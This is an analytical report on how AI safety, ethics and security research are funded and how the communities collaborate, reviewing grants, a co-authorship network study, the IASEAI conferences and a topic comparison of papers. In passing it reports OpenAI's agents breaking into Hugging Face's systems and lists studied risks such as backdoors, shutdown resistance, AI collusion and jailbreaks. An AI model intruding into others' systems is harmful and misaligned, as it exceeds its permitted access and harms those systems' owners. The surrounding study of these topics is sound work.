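AI ethics could grow inside existing philosophy, law, sociology and computer science departments, so universities and research councils pay for much of it from budgets that aren't labelled AI ethics. Its private funders are mostly established American foundations, and their grants are far smaller. In August 2023, for instance, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded, $1.1 million over two.

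Ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, announced Humanity AI on 14 October 2025 and pledged $500 million over five years. MacArthur and Omidyar Network co-chair the initiative (Omidyar Network, 2025). Its pooled fund made its first grants in May 2026, totalling $8 million, and another $10 million was to follow through an open call (Mellon Foundation, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, 2026). The AI Now Institute, DAIR and the Center for Democracy and Technology received $500,000 each. Data & Society leads a $3 million project to give communities a say in how others build and use AI. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution was twenty times as large as this first round.

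AI ethics will also receive less than the full $500 million. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI* names five priorities: democracy, education, culture, labour and security. A grant to help artists protect their work from theft would count towards the total. "Security" here covers driverless cars and automated lending decisions, so little of the security money may reach people who defend systems against attackers.

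AI security depends less on charity, because businesses and governments already pay to protect their computers. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded work on defending machine learning from deception. In the largest recent announcement, OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access to its security tools, training and technical support (The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, 2026). Water utilities, electricity grid operators and community banks are among the first beneficiaries. The subsidy helps them defend themselves with OpenAI's products, but it gives little to a university group that studies how attackers fool AI models.

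The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, funds more than one community. Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for work on biological threats, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people.

| Community | Funder | Latest amount | Recipients or purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, with some security | Coefficient Giving | $351 million in 2025, over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Resolution, Redwood Research, Epoch AI and others | Coefficient Giving |
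| Ethics and wider social effects | Ten foundations in Humanity AI | $500 million over five years from 2025 | Democracy, education, culture, labour, security | MacArthur Foundation |
| Ethics and wider social effects | Humanity AI's pooled fund | $8 million in May 2026, with $10 million to follow | AI Now, DAIR, Data & Society and others | Mellon Foundation |
| Security | OpenAI | $1 billion in subsidised services, announced in September 2026 | Utilities, local governments, community banks | The Straits Times |
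| Safety, security and others | OpenAI Foundation | Over $130 million in preparation in 2026 | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, young people | Zaremba |

These figures can't be added up into a budget for each community. Some are commitments that grantees will spend over several years, one is a pledge, and one is the value of a company's own services. Public lists are also incomplete. The *AI safety funder bulletin* counts Coefficient Giving's public grants but has no figure for its private ones. Lists of grants also leave out what companies spend on their own safety, fairness and security staff, which may be more than any figure in the table.

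A grant's label can also be misleading. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 American nonprofits. Someone adding up funding for AI and society might count the money as ethics funding, but the grants mainly help local charities, arts groups and newsrooms explore how they could use AI.

### A smaller share of a larger total

AI ethics may be getting a smaller share of funding without losing money. If the Humanity AI foundations spread their pledge evenly, they will spend $100 million a year. That is 22% of the combined total with Coefficient Giving's $351 million in 2025, but 9% with its $1 billion in 2026.

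The little evidence on absolute amounts suggests that foundation money for ethics has not fallen. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies, several of which later joined Humanity AI, promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, without a deadline. Humanity AI's pledge two years later was more than twice as large. Ford's support for DAIR rose from $1 million over three years in 2021 to $1.1 million over two years in 2023. But the second pledge may include money from the first, and a pooled grant could replace one that Ford or MacArthur would have made alone.

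Müller and Spielkamp complain that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources". Their main figure, $336 million from Open Philanthropy for alignment research, comes from a 2023 overview and is out of date, because Coefficient Giving committed more than that in a single month of 2026. They also think that research on existential risk takes up so much alignment funding that nearer risks, such as chatbots manipulating their users' emotions, get neglected. That would mean that two kinds of AI safety research are competing for the same money.

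Campos and Schiff write that rivalry over funding and attention has created resentment between the communities, but neither of their two examples involves lost funding. In the first, ethics researchers resented that Hinton had not protested when Google pushed Gebru out. In the second, Gebru criticised the pause letter for dwelling on extinction.

A defender of safety funding can reply that this money would not have gone to AI ethics anyway. Coefficient Giving's other large causes are global health and farm animal welfare, so a dollar withheld from Redwood Research would more likely have bought malaria nets than paid for a study of biased hiring software. Campos and Schiff describe how effective altruists judge a grant by comparing what happens with it to what would happen without it, and the same comparison applies when judging whether ethics research has lost money. Global health and animal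 welfare do not seem to be losing money either, since Coefficient Giving is increasing its grants to both.

This reply answers the charge that safety took money from ethics, but not the complaint about inequality. A field with ten times the money can pay for more policy staff and more fellowships in legislators' offices, and legislators' time is limited. But money isn't the only source of influence. Campos and Schiff note that government documents on AI very often have large sections on ethics, which they consider unusual success for a field concerned with an emerging technology.

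### The grants that the NSF cancelled in 2025

In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a major public funder of computer science, began to cancel grants that no longer fitted its priorities under President Trump. It gave research on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation as examples, and within weeks it had cancelled more than a thousand grants. Both subjects are close to AI ethics, so a project on whether software disadvantages Black job applicants was much more likely to lose its grant than one on making neural networks tolerate noisy images.

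The government's reasons do not suggest that these researchers lost their grants because another community gained. Officials objected to diversity programmes throughout the federal government, and warnings of extinction played no visible part in their objections.

AI safety grew in 2025, but cancelled NSF grants didn't fund that growth. Coefficient Giving's commitments rose by $183 million that year, and its money comes mainly from Good Ventures. At the NSF, technical research on safety and security may have fared better than ethics research. The administration's 2026 budget proposal would have cut the agency by more than half while keeping its spending on AI and quantum research level. Even if safety and security research was spared, it did not necessarily receive money from the cancelled grants. To find out whether it did, one would have to sort both the cancelled grants and whatever the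 NSF funded instead by subject.

### Funders with more than one cause

Competition is easiest to imagine inside a single organisation, where the same people decide on both sets of grants. The OpenAI Foundation is the best place to look for it. In March 2026, the foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year on health research, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience", the last of which was to begin with children, biosecurity and model safety (Taylor, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*; reported in Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion*).

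Zaremba later described the resilience programme as having a fourth area, cybersecurity. He said OpenAI's early team had thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, whereas the foundation now considers alignment only one part of the problem. Cybersecurity would have taken money from the other three areas if the budget had been fixed, but the foundation also intends to spend $25 billion on resilience and health in the coming years. Because Zaremba gives one figure for all four areas, outsiders cannot tell whether model safety got less than it otherwise would have. The four areas do not include discrimination or surveillance, two of the ethics community's central subjects.

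Coefficient Giving has moved slightly in the other direction. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) advertised a Coefficient Giving call for work on AI's risks and benefits for people in low- and middle-income countries, offering $10 million to $30 million in total. That is at most 3% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. The call widens the organisation's interests while its safety grants are nearly tripling, so it doesn't look like a transfer of money from safety to ethics.

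The clearest trade-off occurred within AI safety, where staff time was scarce. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers closed an open call for proposals so they could spend more time creating new organisations, which takes more work per dollar than judging applications. They write in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they would rather have had enough staff to do both.

### Competition for people

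Communities can compete for staff even when no funder changes its budget. A computer scientist who can test a language model for racial bias could often learn to test it for deception. If safety institutes raise their salaries, an ethics institute with an unchanged grant has to pay more for the same person or hire someone less experienced. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to ask for larger budgets, partly to pay higher salaries. An organisation that has just won $500,000 from Humanity AI can hardly match those salaries.

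AI companies are probably the rivals that safety institutes worry about most. Campos and Schiff point out that the companies can offer extremely high wages, as well as data and computing power that few others can afford. Coefficient Giving would like people to move from the companies to safety organisations instead. Through Project Tailwind, it looks for people who could found ambitious safety organisations, and it thinks many of them now work at frontier AI companies.

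Company jobs are not secure in either AI ethics or AI safety. Microsoft dismissed its ethics and society team in March 2023, and in May 2024 OpenAI dissolved the team it had set up to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. Neither case shows a company closing one kind of team to pay for the other.

AI safety and AI ethics may compete for recruits before anyone applies for a job. Ahmed and colleagues describe a typical path into AI safety through a hypothetical student who starts out interested in the ethical consequences of the technology she is learning to build. She might have ended up at FAccT instead. If many real students take that path, ethics loses potential recruits to safety. A hypothetical case can't show how many do, but researchers could survey graduates about which jobs they considered and why they chose one over another.

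Funders are short of grantmaking staff. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its work, and Campos and Schiff found that funders struggle to hire and keep people with advanced technical skills. The OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to head its health programme.

### The fortunes from AI shares

Shares in AI companies may soon change all these proportions. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that Anthropic's seven founders intend to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at that price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, about $75 billion, into a public benefit fund. If the fund spent 1% of that a year, its annual spending would be $750 million, more than the Humanity AI foundations have pledged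 for five years.

AI safety may not get most of this money. According to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026), Anthropic will keep much of its safety research inside the company and has named AI's effects on workers as one possible use of the fund. That use is closer to the traditional concerns of AI ethics. But the founders and some employees have close ties to effective altruism, so their personal gifts may well go to AI safety, along with global health and animal welfare.

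Such money creates a conflict of interest for researchers who are supposed to scrutinise the companies. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help investigate. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, observes that Redwood depends on grants from Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on their share prices. Campos and Schiff warn that funders with friends in the industry may also avoid paying for work that its leaders would find too hostile. Moskovitz and Tuna, who invested early in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit from it personally. That removes one conflict of interest, but the stake's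 value still depends on Anthropic's success.

The expected billions may also be slow to arrive. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy whom Pollard interviewed, thinks AI's new rich will feel unusual urgency to give, but he finds that few technology executives have given away their fortunes. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027.

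## Who writes with whom: co-authorship across conferences and the attempt at a joint one

Joint papers show more directly than budgets whether two communities work together. In December 2025, Roytburg and Miller, of Carnegie Mellon and Emory universities, published a study of such papers at twelve conferences. They found that safety and ethics researchers mostly write with people from their own community. Their data support this, though the divide is probably narrower than their headline figure of 83.1% suggests. The data give much less support to their other main claim, that the links between the communities depend on a handful of people.

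### From 102,329 papers to 6,442

The study began with the 102,329 papers that the twelve venues published from 2020 to 2025, except the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, which were not yet available. Four venues are general conferences on AI and machine learning (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), and five cover language processing. The other three are FAccT, AIES and SaTML, the conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, partly because many later appear at conferences and would be counted twice.

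To find relevant papers, they drew up 114 keywords for safety, such as "reward hacking" and "corrigibility", and 102 for ethics, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". In a test on 225 papers they had sorted by hand, the keywords caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but the false-positive rates were 41% and 56%. To remove the false positives, they used Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to screen the titles and abstracts of the roughly 11,800 papers that matched a keyword, keeping only those mainly about safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

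Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions. They agreed with each other on 111, and one agreed with the model on 109 and the other on 113. Roytburg and Miller report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between the two people, but that figure is the raw agreement rate, 111 divided by 120. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, so the real kappa must be lower. The filter still looks dependable.

The labels are a weaker part of the study. Each paper's score is the share of its matching keywords that come from the safety list. The 2,874 papers that score 1 are labelled "pure" safety, the 2,959 that score 0 are "pure" ethics, and the 609 in between (9.5%) are "mixed". But the safety list includes everyday research words such as "testing" and "validation", and a single one of these could make a study of racial bias count as mixed. Roytburg and Miller also instructed Gemini to put every paper under safety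 or ethics. They don't report comparing its answers with the keyword labels, which would have been an easy check.

Authors were labelled the same way, based on all their papers together. Of those with at least two papers, 51.0% are mixed. The published totals imply about 9% for those with only one. The more papers someone writes, the more likely one of them contains a word from the other list. Some of these mixed authors must really work on both subjects, but the labels don't show how many.

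### Four in five collaborations

Roytburg and Miller then built a network that links any two authors who have written a paper together. They excluded people with only one paper, which left 4,564 authors. Their main measure is homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group. Homophily was 83.1% for the whole network, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

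The overall figure is higher than both of the others because each link between the two sides is counted in both communities' figures but only once in the total. As an illustration that is not from the paper, suppose a network has 100 links between safety researchers, 77 between ethics researchers and 36 between the two sides. Safety researchers take part in 136 links, of which 100, or 73.5%, stay within safety. Ethics researchers take part in 113, of which 77, or about 68%, stay within ethics. Overall, 177 of the 213 links, or 83.1%, stay on one side.

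In the made-up network, safety researchers have about 55% of the link ends and ethics researchers 45%. If everyone chose co-authors at random, about 51% of links would join people from the same side. The network's share is 83%, about two thirds of the way from random mixing to complete separation.

Roytburg and Miller tested whether chance could explain the homophily they found, using two "null models", artificial networks without a divide. One keeps all the links but assigns the safety and ethics labels at random. The other keeps each author's number of links but changes who is linked to whom. In 1,000 runs of each, homophily almost never reached the observed level.

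Neither null model accounts for a circularity in the labels. A joint paper links its authors and also helps determine their labels, so co-authors automatically tend to get the same label. Suppose every author writes two papers, each on a randomly chosen side, and a coin toss decides the label of anyone with one of each. Then 62.5% of links would join people with the same label, even though nobody prefers either side. The real effect could be larger or smaller. For each link, a better study would label the authors using only their other papers.

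Another problem is that Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they counted mixed authors. By their definition, a pure safety author has only pure safety papers and a pure ethics author only pure ethics papers, so the two can never have written a paper together. Yet their network contains links between safety and ethics researchers, so they must have assigned at least some mixed authors to one side. The published percentages also suggest this, because the arithmetic of the made-up network, which has only two groups, reproduces all the overall homophily figures in the paper to within rounding.

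Roytburg and Miller are therefore wrong to describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". If two authors who lean towards safety write a paper on fairness together, their link counts as one within safety, even though both have worked on ethics.

The two communities look less separate in a second network, which links papers that share an author. Overall homophily is 71.2%, compared with about 52% under random mixing. For safety papers it is only 46.5%, so more than half of their links lead to ethics papers. Roytburg and Miller attribute the difference to a few authors who write for both sides and so connect many papers, but their own count of mixed authors suggests there may be more than a few.

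In *Closing the Gap*, the blogger bradleclerc compares the 83.1% with the 64.8% of collaborations that stayed within one discipline in a study of Brazilian science, and concludes that safety and ethics researchers hardly cooperate at all. As bradleclerc admits, the two figures are not directly comparable. If researchers chose collaborators at random, about 51% of collaborations would stay within one group if there were two groups of similar size, but only 12.5% if there were eight equally large disciplines.

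bradleclerc also blames funding. Suppose a researcher wants to find out how a language model encodes racial bias by examining the model's inner workings. Safety funders might find the proposal too concerned with justice, and ethics funders might find it too technical. This is plausible, given how little the two groups of donors overlap, but bradleclerc doesn't give an example of a proposal that failed for this reason. Roytburg and Miller point to differences in outlook as well. Besides the distraction claim, they mention that some engineers find it hard to turn a demand for "justice" into a change in how they train a model.

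### Do a few people hold the fields together?

A chain of co-authors can connect researchers who have never worked together. If a safety researcher and an ethics researcher have a co-author in common, that chain has two steps. Roytburg and Miller found the shortest chain for each pair of safety and ethics researchers and counted how many ran through the best-connected authors. They then removed the authors with the most co-authors and counted again. The table gives the percentage of shortest chains that ran through the top 1% and the top 5% of authors.

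| Authors removed | Top 1%, real network | Top 1%, labels shuffled | Top 1%, links rewired | Top 5%, real network | Top 5%, labels shuffled | Top 5%, links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.0 | 52.9 | 38.3 | 88.1 | 86.4 | 77.0 |
| 50 | 13.2 | 14.1 | 3.6 | 84.9 | 82.5 | 63.4 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 77.5 | 44.2 |
| 200 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.8 | 47.5 | 18.3 |

The top 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the chains. When Roytburg and Miller assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, the same authors still lay on 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore arises because prolific authors with many collaborators connect people in any field. The divide between safety and ethics adds about five percentage points for the top 1% and less than two for the top 5%.

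Removing the 100 authors with the most co-authors cuts the share of shortest chains that run through the top 1% of authors to zero. This is also less alarming than it seems, because the same thing happens in both null models. The top 1% of 4,564 authors is about 46 people, and the removal probably takes out all of them. bradleclerc misread this figure and reported that connectivity between the communities drops to zero. Many chains still existed, since 81.8% of the shortest ones then ran through the top 5%.

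Roytburg and Miller's own figures contradict their claim that connectivity falls much faster in the real network than in the null models. Removing 200 authors lowered the top 5%'s share by 37 points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired links.

Their homophily figures are better evidence. Removing the 400 best-connected authors raised homophily from 83.1% to 90.7%, which suggests that these authors cross the boundary more often than others do. But 400 people are almost 9% of the network, which is not a small number. When Roytburg and Miller published the paper in conference proceedings in July 2026, the new abstract no longer included the sentence about removing a small number of authors, though it still called work across the boundary "structurally fragile".

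They also measured how many pairs of researchers a chain of at most five steps could connect. It connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random, which supports the idea of a divide. But it connected 23.6% of safety pairs and only 15.0% of ethics pairs, so ethics researchers were slightly easier to reach from the safety side than from within ethics. Ethics research seems to consist of many small groups with few links among them. With seven steps, the gap between the communities was no longer statistically significant.

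The 21.5% benchmark looks too high. Shuffling labels doesn't change the network, so the expected figure for a safety–ethics pair should be the average for all pairs. For two groups of similar size, the observed figures average about 18%. Perhaps the shuffled version also included the mixed authors, who have written more papers and probably have more collaborators. If so, part of the gap comes from how well connected those authors are.

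AI security is almost absent from the study. SaTML, the only venue devoted to it, supplied 112 of the 6,442 papers, or 1.7%. The study includes none of the large computer security conferences, such as USENIX Security. Roytburg and Miller also told Gemini to reject papers about protecting systems from traditional cyberattacks, but their safety keywords include "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection", which security researchers study. Some of the people they call safety researchers may therefore belong to the security community. Measuring how often safety and security researchers work together would require adding the security conferences and labelling security separately.

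Many safety researchers publish on web forums or through their companies, so conference papers also leave out much of what they write. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that people can read and use one another's work without writing a paper together. Their homophily figures combine all six years, so they can't show whether the communities are growing closer.

### Proposals for a reconciliation, 2018 to 2021

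Several researchers tried to bring the camps together before the quarrel over the open letters. They usually described the dispute as one between people concerned with near-term AI and people concerned with long-term AI, which is similar but not identical to the division between ethics and safety.

In *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence* (2018), Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophic risk, called the two camps "presentists" and "futurists". He argued that their disagreement mattered less than the one between "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, and "intellectualists", who develop it because the problems are interesting. Presentists and futurists can both be societalists, and both would gain if more computer scientists felt responsible for the effects of their work. Baum thought it would often be wise to emphasise near-term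 AI, since more researchers and officials were interested in it.

This is a good argument for an alliance, but it doesn't settle how the allies should divide a budget. A presentist and a futurist may agree that AI should benefit society and still want the same grant for different projects.

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued that it was a mistake to separate near-term from long-term questions because the two are connected. Methods that make today's systems more reliable or easier to understand may help with more powerful ones, and the rules governments adopt now will influence how they deal with later systems. The argument applies to some problems more than others. A method for tracing why a model rejected a loan application might also help to detect deception, but compensating the rejected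 applicant would do little to prevent a loss of control.

In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that the ethics and safety communities cooperate on selected policies while keeping their separate outlooks. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a particular decision but disagree about the principles behind it. For example, an ethics researcher might support compulsory audits because hiring software discriminates, and a safety researcher because a future model might help someone make a weapon. They could campaign for the same law without settling which danger is greater.

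Baum and the Cambridge researchers hoped for something closer to integration, while Stix and Maas would have been content with a coalition between separate communities. Stix and Maas's proposal is the easiest to carry out because nobody has to change their mind about existential risk. But the agreement may break down when lawmakers have to decide what auditors will look for, because researchers who agree on audits may want different tests.

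In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) still describe the tension as persistent. They think it increasingly shapes which risks governments and companies put first.

### A joint association

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has tried to bring the two communities together. According to CDAC Network, a humanitarian organisation affiliated with it, the association grew out of the period after the Bletchley summit, when international cooperation had begun to stall. A steering committee formed in May 2024 under Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the best-known advocates of AI safety. The association became a nonprofit that November and now has more than 2,000 members.

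The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its first conference on 6 and 7 February 2025 at the Paris headquarters of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, just before an international AI summit there. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* describes the event as free but invitation-only. Applicants had to explain their interest or propose a talk or poster. CDAC Network writes that the conference drew "thousands of participants", which seems high for an event of this kind and may include people who watched online.

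Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI* reports more than 40 talks, on subjects from safety engineering to disinformation. Knott's notes in *What happened at the Paris AI Summit* show that the speakers disagreed about the main danger. The economist Joseph Stiglitz considered AI's main problems social and political, and worried most about inequality. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute warned that nobody knows how to control artificial general intelligence, and said nobody needs it because simpler "tool AI" could do the useful work. Kate Crawford, who studies AI's social and environmental costs, wanted regulators to require companies to report their energy use and emissions in full.

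A conference can put such people on one programme without getting them to work together. The session on social choice, the theory of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, came closer to giving them a shared research problem. Developers often train chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer and combining the replies with a statistical model. Evi Micha treated this as a kind of election. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's summary of her talk, she showed that the widely used Bradley-Terry-Luce model violates basic principles for combining preferences, and she proposed other rules. Safety researchers need a sound rule to train a system to do what people want, and ethics researchers want to know whose preferences the rule favours.

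The safety side seems to have more weight in the association. Russell is its president, and the Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026) records a grant of $1.95 million for general support. A representative of an American advocacy group wrote in the Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) that the first conference mainly brought together people "already committed to AI safety". However, the representative may have used "safety" broadly enough to include Stiglitz and Crawford.

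Prominent ethics researchers have still joined the association. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four who answered the pause letter in 2023, sits on the community committee of its council, so she helps to guide an organisation that the letter's publisher funds. Sasha Luccioni is on the same committee. Roytburg and Miller cite her 2023 TED talk, "AI is dangerous, but not for the reasons you think", as a sign of the divide. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has become an affiliate. CDAC Network says its director, Helen McElhinney, will chair a working group on people's right to know when AI influences decisions about them, a long-standing concern of the ethics community. Ethics seems to be keeping its topics rather than being taken over, but this shows little about which side would win if the association had to choose.

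The second conference ran from 24 to 26 February 2026 at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* puts attendance at more than 800 researchers from 65 countries. A panel on human rights and social norms included discussion of an index of countries' AI policies and democratic values, according to the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris*. The Jožef Stefan Institute's *Global Experts Gather in Paris for International Conference* reports calls for international "red lines" for AI development.

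One of the systems on show addressed concerns of both the safety and ethics communities. DFKI's *IASEAI‘2026 Conference* describes GRACE, a design for autonomous AI agents by researchers at DFKI, a German AI research centre, and their partners. A "moral module" uses a person's feedback to learn rules about which actions are acceptable in which circumstances. A "decision module" chooses the most effective action those rules allow, and a "guardian" checks that the agent obeys them. The researchers' example was an AI therapy assistant. Keeping an agent within limits is a typical safety problem, while deciding which limits a therapist should respect, and who may set them, is a question for ethics.

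Most of the published papers seem to belong more clearly to one side. The proceedings of the IASEAI conference contain 58 items, including a test of whether frontier models can act stealthily and recognise their own situation, and a draft treaty against building superintelligence too early. Others deal with bias in text and images, or compare AI companies' environmental policies with their actual impact. Titles are only a rough guide, since a paper on evaluating models could cover both deception and discrimination. But Roytburg and Miller, whose own study appeared in these proceedings, complain that even IASEAI's call for papers tends to put safety and ethics topics in separate tracks. This arrangement is closer to "compartmentalized coexistence" than to "critical bridging", two of the four relations that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish.

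The association has had little visible effect on governments. Its first conference ended with a ten-point call to action, which included requests for more publicly funded research and for measures against social disruption from AI. At the summit that followed, 58 countries backed a statement. By Knott's account, it contained nothing concrete about AI's risks and did not mention the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley. This is a harsh test, because the call came only days before the summit, when diplomats had probably finished most of the text.

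Whether the conferences lead to more joint research is easier to test. Roytburg and Miller want shared tracks, reviewers from both fields, and doctoral workshops that require technical researchers and social scientists to write together. They also propose common benchmarks, such as one that a model passes only if it resists jailbreaks and treats different groups fairly. Their data can't show whether IASEAI has helped, because IASEAI was not among the twelve venues. But its first conference was by invitation, so the organisers could compare the researchers they admitted with similar applicants they turned away. If those admitted went on to write more papers with people from the other community, that would be good evidence that a shared venue brings the communities closer.

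## What each community studies: a comparison of 3,555 papers

Researchers who never write together may still work on the same problems. In a study published in March 2026 and extended in October, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for such problems in 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. They found many shared subjects, but few papers in which one field discusses the other's ideas.

### Two sets of papers, collected differently

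The ethics papers come from conference proceedings, mainly FAccT and AIES. For safety, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh extended an existing collection with papers from 35 laboratories and other organisations, and from individual researchers listed in an earlier survey. The 35 include Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but also OpenAI, Meta and Google Research, whose staff publish many ordinary machine learning papers as well.

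The 3,550 papers seem to include some of that ordinary machine learning. The study's example of a paper on malicious deepfakes is "Consistency Models", in which OpenAI researchers proposed a faster way to generate images. The study also lists self-supervised learning, a standard training technique, among the methods that only safety researchers discuss. Part of the contrast it finds is therefore between ethics and machine learning in general.

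Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh first used software to group papers by topic and map which terms occur together. This helped them draw up detailed lists of risks and ways to reduce them ("mitigation strategies"), which they then used to tag the papers. They shuffled the order of papers and categories to limit bias, but nobody repeated the tagging independently.

### What only one side studies

Words for racial disparity, injustice and facial recognition occur almost only in the ethics papers. So does "recourse", a person's means of changing or challenging an automated decision. Only the safety papers use words for catastrophic risks, or for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The safety papers also discuss the risk of AI systems colluding with one another or improving themselves.

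The remedies differ too. Ethics researchers invite affected people to help design a system, and study how unfairness combines across race, sex and other categories. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found these methods almost entirely absent from safety research. Safety researchers trace the circuits inside a neural network, or monitor the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. But calling a method "exclusive" to one community is sometimes too strong. The study lists machine unlearning (removing particular information from a trained model) as a safety method, but later cites an AIES paper about it.

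Safety research focuses less on extinction than the public quarrel would suggest. The most common tag on the safety list of risks is "suboptimal modeling choices", with 282 uses. Misspecified goals and rewards have 145 and instrumental goals 120, but self-improving AI has only 37 and resistance to shutdown 34. The sampling probably exaggerates this gap, since ordinary machine-learning papers would add to the count for modeling choices but not to those for self-improvement or shutdown. In ethics research, the lack of good ways to measure fairness has 319 uses, while the energy use and carbon footprint of AI, a familiar theme in public criticism of the industry, have only 14.

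### Problems that both communities study

At least six problems appear in both sets of papers, usually with a different question attached.

| Problem | What ethics researchers tend to ask | What safety researchers tend to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Can people understand a decision about them and act on it? | What happens inside the model, and can people monitor and control it? |
| Benchmarks | Do the tests reveal unfair outcomes? | Do the tests reveal weak performance, misuse or uncontrollable capabilities? |
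| Governance | Who is liable for harm? | Is the system reliable throughout its life? |
| Data transparency | Does the training data include copyrighted or abusive material? | What has the model memorised, and how well does it generalise? |
| Distribution shift | Does a fair system stay fair when the data change? | Does a working system keep working when the data change? |
| Malicious use | How can developers prevent impersonation and unethical commands? | How do attackers get past a model's safeguards? |

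Of the six, malicious use is the weakest evidence of convergence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call it an increasing focus in both fields, but the ethics list's category for jailbreaking and cyberattacks has only seven tags. The study also doesn't treat AI security as a separate field, so attacks on models mostly count as safety research.

The most striking overlap among the remedies is in work on human values. Ethics and safety researchers both try to find out what people want and to make AI systems act on it. Ethics researchers pay more attention to whose values a system adopts, while safety researchers focus more on whether it adopts them at all.

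A remedy from one side can make the other side's problem worse. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a 2021 paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, who reported that methods for reducing toxic speech had biased models against marginalised groups. They also cite a proof that it is harder for a system to learn both robustly and privately than to do either alone.

### Safety papers have moved towards ethics papers

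Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured whether the two literatures are growing more alike. They used software to turn each document into an "embedding", a long list of numbers, so that documents with similar meanings get similar lists. They then compared each year's safety papers with the average ethics paper, and each year's ethics papers with the average safety paper. Similarity rose over time because safety papers came closer to the average ethics paper, while ethics papers did not move towards safety in the same way.

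Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may have caused some of the recent convergence by making scientific prose more uniform. But researchers in both communities use such tools, so both sets of papers should have moved. A change in what safety researchers study could better explain the one-sided movement. Many older safety papers are about robots and game-playing agents, while newer ones are about language models, which ethics researchers also study. Repeating the calculation with papers written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would show whether the convergence began without the tools. In the October revision, the convergence result appears only in a supplement, and it is too weak to support much of an argument.

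### Four modes of engagement

Researchers can study similar subjects without taking one another's arguments seriously, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. "Engagement" is how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions, and "integration" is how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, and the combinations of high and low scores give four modes.

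| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 95.97% | 94.81% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.19% | 2.14% |

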